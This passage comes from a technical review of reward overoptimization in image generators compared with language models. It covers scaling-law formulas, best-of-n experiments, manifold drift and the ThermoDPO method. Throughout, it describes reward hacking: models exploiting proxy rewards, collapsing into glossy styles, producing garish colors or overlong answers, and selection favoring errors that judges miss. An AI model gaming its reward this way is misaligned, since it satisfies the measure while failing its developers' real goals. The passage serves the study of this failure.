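Krea's prompt rewriter also tended to collapse into a single safe, high-scoring style when its training relied mainly on image rewards. The team added a reward for visual variety within each group, and variety quickly declined whenever they reduced that reward too far. Prompt rewriting and overoptimization therefore aren't always separate explanations for the glossy look, since the rewriter itself can be overoptimized.

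Other developers reward realistic skin directly:

- In the Qwen work, Xu and colleagues trained their portrait judge on ratings of facial attractiveness as well as skin and hair texture.
- *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a judge that checks for pores and subtle differences in skin tone and fails skin that looks plastic or waxy.
- *PortraitGen* (2026) uses a reward that penalizes oily skin and other signs of AI generation.

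These rewards suggest that developers consider the glossy look a flaw in at least some images. The rewards could also conflict, since a reward for attractive faces may favor the smooth skin that a reward for realism penalizes.

### Whether people like the look

If most users prefer glossy pictures, training that produces them has raised the gold reward and isn't overoptimization. Some evidence suggests they do. The University of Oxford's *AI-generated food images look tastier than real ones* reports that consumers generally preferred AI-generated pictures of food to real ones, especially when they didn't know which were which. But the study covers only food, and idealized portions or arrangements may explain the preference better than gloss does.

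Aesthetics and realism can diverge. In human ratings reported in *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), the LongCat generator scored higher than Qwen-Image on realism but slightly lower on aesthetics. Other evidence suggests that developers can reduce the glossy look without losing users' approval. Black Forest Labs report that FLUX.1 Krea matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests.

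Krea's criticism of pooled preferences points to a middle possibility, in which the reward model is accurate but optimizing one average for everyone can still serve each user poorly. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of users rate gritty photographs 9 and minimalist drawings 3, while the other half do the reverse, and everyone rates a glossy compromise 7. The compromise has the highest average, 7 against 6 for either alternative, so accurate training on pooled ratings would favor it, even though each user would be happier with a model tuned to the style they rate 9.

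People's preference for glossy images may also be short-lived. The Interline, which covers fashion technology, reports audience fatigue with "too perfect" AI images and describes campaigns by Saint Laurent and Brunello Cucinelli that used deliberately blurred, grainy or underlit photographs. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who love AI-generated art tend to think a human made it. If recognizing an image as AI-generated makes people like it less, a look that wins early comparisons could lose its appeal as it becomes familiar. One-off votes between two images would be slow to show that decline.

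Those votes may reward attractive faces as well as gloss. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that such faces bias both public rankings and reward models.

### What undisclosed training leaves unknown

For most commercial generators, outsiders can't test the predictions in the earlier table. *HunyuanImage 3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens to better understand prompts* reports that Tencent didn't disclose the generator's training data, the models that filtered and captioned it, or the reward model. The generator led a public ranking when the article appeared. The yellowish tint in OpenAI's images could come from a reward, from training images or from a deliberate choice, and outsiders can't tell which from the pictures alone.

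Even open releases often change several things at once. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* says the model has "softer post-training" and rawer, more textured output than Krea 2 Medium, which fits the tuning explanation, but Large is also more than twice Medium's size. Krea has released a base checkpoint, RAW, alongside Turbo, which is both tuned and distilled, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of tuning from those of distillation.

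A developer could separate the causes by releasing the checkpoint from the end of each training stage and generating images from the same prompts at the same guidance weight. Viewers would then need to rate both how glossy the images look and how much they like them, because only a drop in how much they like them would show overoptimization.

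## How the findings compare with language models

For language models, researchers have fitted formulas that relate the gold reward to how far optimization has moved the model from its starting point. Developers can use these formulas to estimate where overoptimization will begin.

### The 2022 curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human ratings by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. They used the gold model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

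Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold reward. The curves that fit best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it declines. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400. The team proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

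Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the falling part of these curves. In the earlier example of two rewards with independent errors, the gold reward rose by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain and never fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on.

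The reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold measure and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 formulas don't include the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add it using a simple model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average gold reward by more than

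σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Both limits arise because the highest of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is roughly σ · √(2 · log N) above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the data can at most identify the best of those 2pM. A KL budget of K is enough to select roughly the best of exp(K) answers. The budget should therefore grow in step with log M, since a larger one adds risk but no information.

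Under this law, the limit set by the data rises slowly as the dataset grows. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, M, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that reward, log M 99.0 percent, √M 80.3 percent and M 57.1 percent. The reward clearly grows slowly with more data, but the first two formulas fit almost equally well. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest proxy's results slightly better than √(log M) did. The team didn't train a language model against the proxies or use human preferences.

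The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy is the average of the gold rewards consistent with the data. Optimizing that average can't lower the expected gold reward, but real reward models fall short of this ideal.

If the law held for images with p = 1, the 5 million votes that Ban and colleagues used would support a gain only 7 percent larger than PickScore's 583,747 comparisons would. That would fit their finding that training against either reward alone led to overoptimization.

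### The missing curve for images

No one seems to have fitted an equivalent curve to an image generator. Wang and colleagues plot a gold score that falls as the proxy rises, but they don't fit a formula, and their gold score comes from preference models.

The closest best-of-n experiment, in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 398 new GenEval-style prompts. A vision-language model picked one image from each set, and two automatic judges checked it. The share of correct images rose from 41.2 percent for single images to 58.8 percent at n = 16 and 60.3 percent at n = 32. On the 156 hardest prompts, it rose from 5.4 percent to 30.9 percent at n = 128. The gold reward therefore showed no clear decline, but even n = 128 gives a KL divergence of only 3.9, compared with 10 at n = 60,000.

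In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a much earlier decline. As the number of candidate actions increased from 5 to 50, the proxy reward kept rising while the reward from an accurate simulator fell.

The peak's location depends on the highest scores wrong outputs can get, according to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026). Suppose half of the images are correct, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong images' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A correct image scores higher than a wrong one 67 percent of the time, but 94 percent of the images that score above 4 are wrong.

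To fit the curve for images, researchers would need gold scores at much larger n, and proxies of several sizes trained on different amounts of data from one gold source. This is feasible. At Bhatnagar's speed of 1.75 seconds per image, making 8,192 images for each of 128 prompts would take about 510 GPU hours. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates that training the GenEval model takes about 2,000 GPU hours.

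The gold source also has to differ from the proxy. In Bhatnagar's first human check, a vision-language judge passed 35 percent of the wrong images selected by a similar vision-language model, but only 19 percent of the wrong images from the Flow-GRPO model. Selection had favored mistakes that vision-language models overlook. People rated the selected images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the Flow-GRPO model's images. The vision-language judge's ratings showed no gap, while a detector-based judge's ratings showed a gap of 10.8 points.

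For reinforcement learning, the horizontal axis is also a problem because, as Jena and colleagues note, researchers can calculate only an upper bound on the KL divergence between finished images. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward would avoid this. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on such a plot, and they advise against using KL to compare optimizers.

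In the 2022 language-model experiments, the gold reward depended only on the KL divergence reached, so a KL penalty acted like early stopping. This result may partly carry over to diffusion models. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that runs with and without a penalty showed similar reward hacking at comparable rewards. However, that comparison was qualitative, and in the Flow-GRPO runs on GenEval, the penalty preserved image quality at equal accuracy.

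### Why images might be easier to exploit

An image can change by tiny amounts in any direction, and in the earlier CLIP attacks such changes added up to a large gain in score. In text, the smallest possible change is to add, remove or replace a whole token, which a reader can usually notice.

Rewards also have usable gradients with respect to pixels. In text generation, choosing a token interrupts the gradient, and workarounds such as the blended tokens in CosyVoice 3 only approximate it.

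Few image qualities can be checked exactly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* contrasts image rewards with text rewards that check whether an answer is correct.

The training algorithms also differ, though perhaps less than some papers suggest. Wang and colleagues attribute GRPO's faulty clipping in flow models to the Gaussian denoising steps, which push probability ratios below 1, and call this a key distinction from language models. But for samples from the old model, the average log ratio is never positive for any kind of output, including tokens, because it equals the negative of a KL divergence. The effect is probably larger in flow models because each denoising step changes thousands of numbers at once.

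Another difference could make it harder for flow models to exploit a reward. Zhang and Liu point out that a language model can learn to make its choices more random, while a flow model can't increase the noise that its sampler adds. This limits the flow model's search for new outputs, including ones that exploit the reward.

### Leaving the image manifold

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* makes the argument geometrically. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the paper treats this part as a smooth, thin surface called a manifold. A well-trained generator's outputs lie on this surface.

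Exact training with a KL penalty can't produce images off this surface, because it only reweights images the reference model can already generate.

A real update changes the velocities, which moves the images themselves. For a given starting noise, the paper splits the finished image's movement into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. It proves that if the perpendicular part isn't zero, any sufficiently small gradient step takes the image off the surface.

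For example, suppose the points lie on a circle of radius 1 and the reward is a point's horizontal position. Reweighting picks points farther to the right on the circle. A gradient step moves the point itself, so a point at 45 degrees that moves 0.1 to the right ends up off the circle, 1.07 from the center.

The theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition. For example, a point at the top of the circle that moves 0.1 to the right has no perpendicular movement at first but still ends up slightly off the circle. The theorem also does not show whether every preference update meets the condition, how far images drift, or whether they look worse.

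Its description of a thin surface is also idealized. Bhatnagar notes that image models give every image some probability, so the claim about zero probability matters little in practice. A more useful result is that, for rewards between 0 and 1, exact training can make an image at most exp(1/β) times as likely. At β = 0.1, a fault that appears once in a million images could rise to at most 2.2 percent of the output. The same bound applies to text.

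### ThermoDPO

The paper's main example of drift is FlowDPO, a version of DPO for flow models. FlowDPO lowers the velocity error on the preferred image relative to the error on the rejected one. It can do this by increasing the error on the rejected image, which pushes the model away from that image without specifying what it should move toward.

The proposed remedy, ThermoDPO, adds an anchor to the preferred image. The version used in the experiments minimizes

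τ · log(1 + exp((Δ_w − Δ_l)/τ) + exp((1 − t)² · ℓ_w/τ))

Here ℓ_w is the squared velocity error on the preferred image at noise level t. Δ_w and Δ_l are how much the model's error differs from the reference model's on the preferred and rejected images. The first exponential is the FlowDPO part, and the second penalizes any error on the preferred image, most strongly near the end of sampling. The temperature τ controls the balance between them.

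The toy experiment used points on a curved surface in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred regions. The strict score averages the share of points on the surface and the share that are both on the surface and in a preferred region. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is ordinary training on only the preferred examples.

| Method | In a preferred region | On the surface | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
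| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% | 0 |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 0.629 |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 0.666 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 93.6% | 88.3% | 0.858 |
| ThermoDPO | 92.7% | 92.2% | 0.899 |

FlowDPO at β = 1 shows the failure clearly: nearly all of its points reached the preferred regions, but none stayed on the surface. The paper mainly compares its new method's score of 0.899 with FlowDPO's best score of 0.629. Simply training on good examples scored 0.858, so most of the improvement over FlowDPO didn't require the new method.

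The results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are similar. All the methods trained on the same preference pairs for text accuracy, and these scores use the usual guidance weight of 4.5:

| Model | Text accuracy (trained) | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
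| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

ThermoDPO had the highest average gain over all four measures, which include the trained task, at 16.0 percent against 13.1 percent for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On the other three, rejection-sampling fine-tuning gained 9.0 percent on average and ThermoDPO 5.5 percent. ThermoDPO's advantage is that it learned much more of the task while still improving the other measures. At a guidance weight of 2, however, it scored below the original model's usual results on all three of those measures.

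The image experiments don't measure distance from a manifold, so FlowDPO's lower scores could reflect either drift away from one or a shift toward poor images that the model could already make.

### Evidence from discrete outputs

Reward training also gave Janus-Pro garish color and malformed objects, even though the model generates images as tokens rather than continuous outputs. This kind of exploitation therefore doesn't require continuous outputs, though they could still make it faster or worse.

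Language models exploit learned rewards too. Gao and colleagues mention optimized models that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Length in text is much like saturated color in images. Both often accompany quality, but optimization can push them too far. In the 2024 DPO experiments, correcting for length in the training objective didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

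Exact checks don't reliably prevent reward hacking in image models. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that hacking is typically more severe with verifiable rewards such as GenEval than with preference models, and that it produces missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. The severity may depend on how much of the user's goal the check covers. Someone with a math problem mostly wants a correct final answer, whereas a correct object count is only a small part of what makes a good picture.

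Image faults may also be easier to notice. A viewer can spot an oversaturated sky at a glance, while finding a false claim in a page of fluent text takes careful reading and perhaps some research. People could therefore complain more about image models even if overoptimization damages image and language models equally.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Best-of-n would be a good place to start comparing text and image models, because it uses no gradients and its KL divergence depends on n in the same way for both. The proxies for both media should have the same number of parameters and comparisons, the same rate of wrong labels and similar accuracy on ordinary outputs. Researchers could measure gold scores in standard deviations of the original model's scores and then compare the fitted β.

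The gold judges need equal care. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a useful design for text: the training judge and a panel of three stronger models grade the same answers against the same criteria, so any gap between their grades comes from the judges rather than different standards. An image version could use checklists, with people checking a sample because the panel might miss the same faults as the training judge. Human raters would need enough time to find faults, whether they are judging text or images.

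Best-of-n can't test the argument about tiny changes because it only chooses among ordinary outputs. To test it, researchers could use policy gradients to train a token-based image generator and a diffusion model of similar quality against the same reward, then compare their gold rewards at equal proxy reward. Repeating the diffusion run with reward backpropagation would show how much additional damage the reward model's gradients cause.
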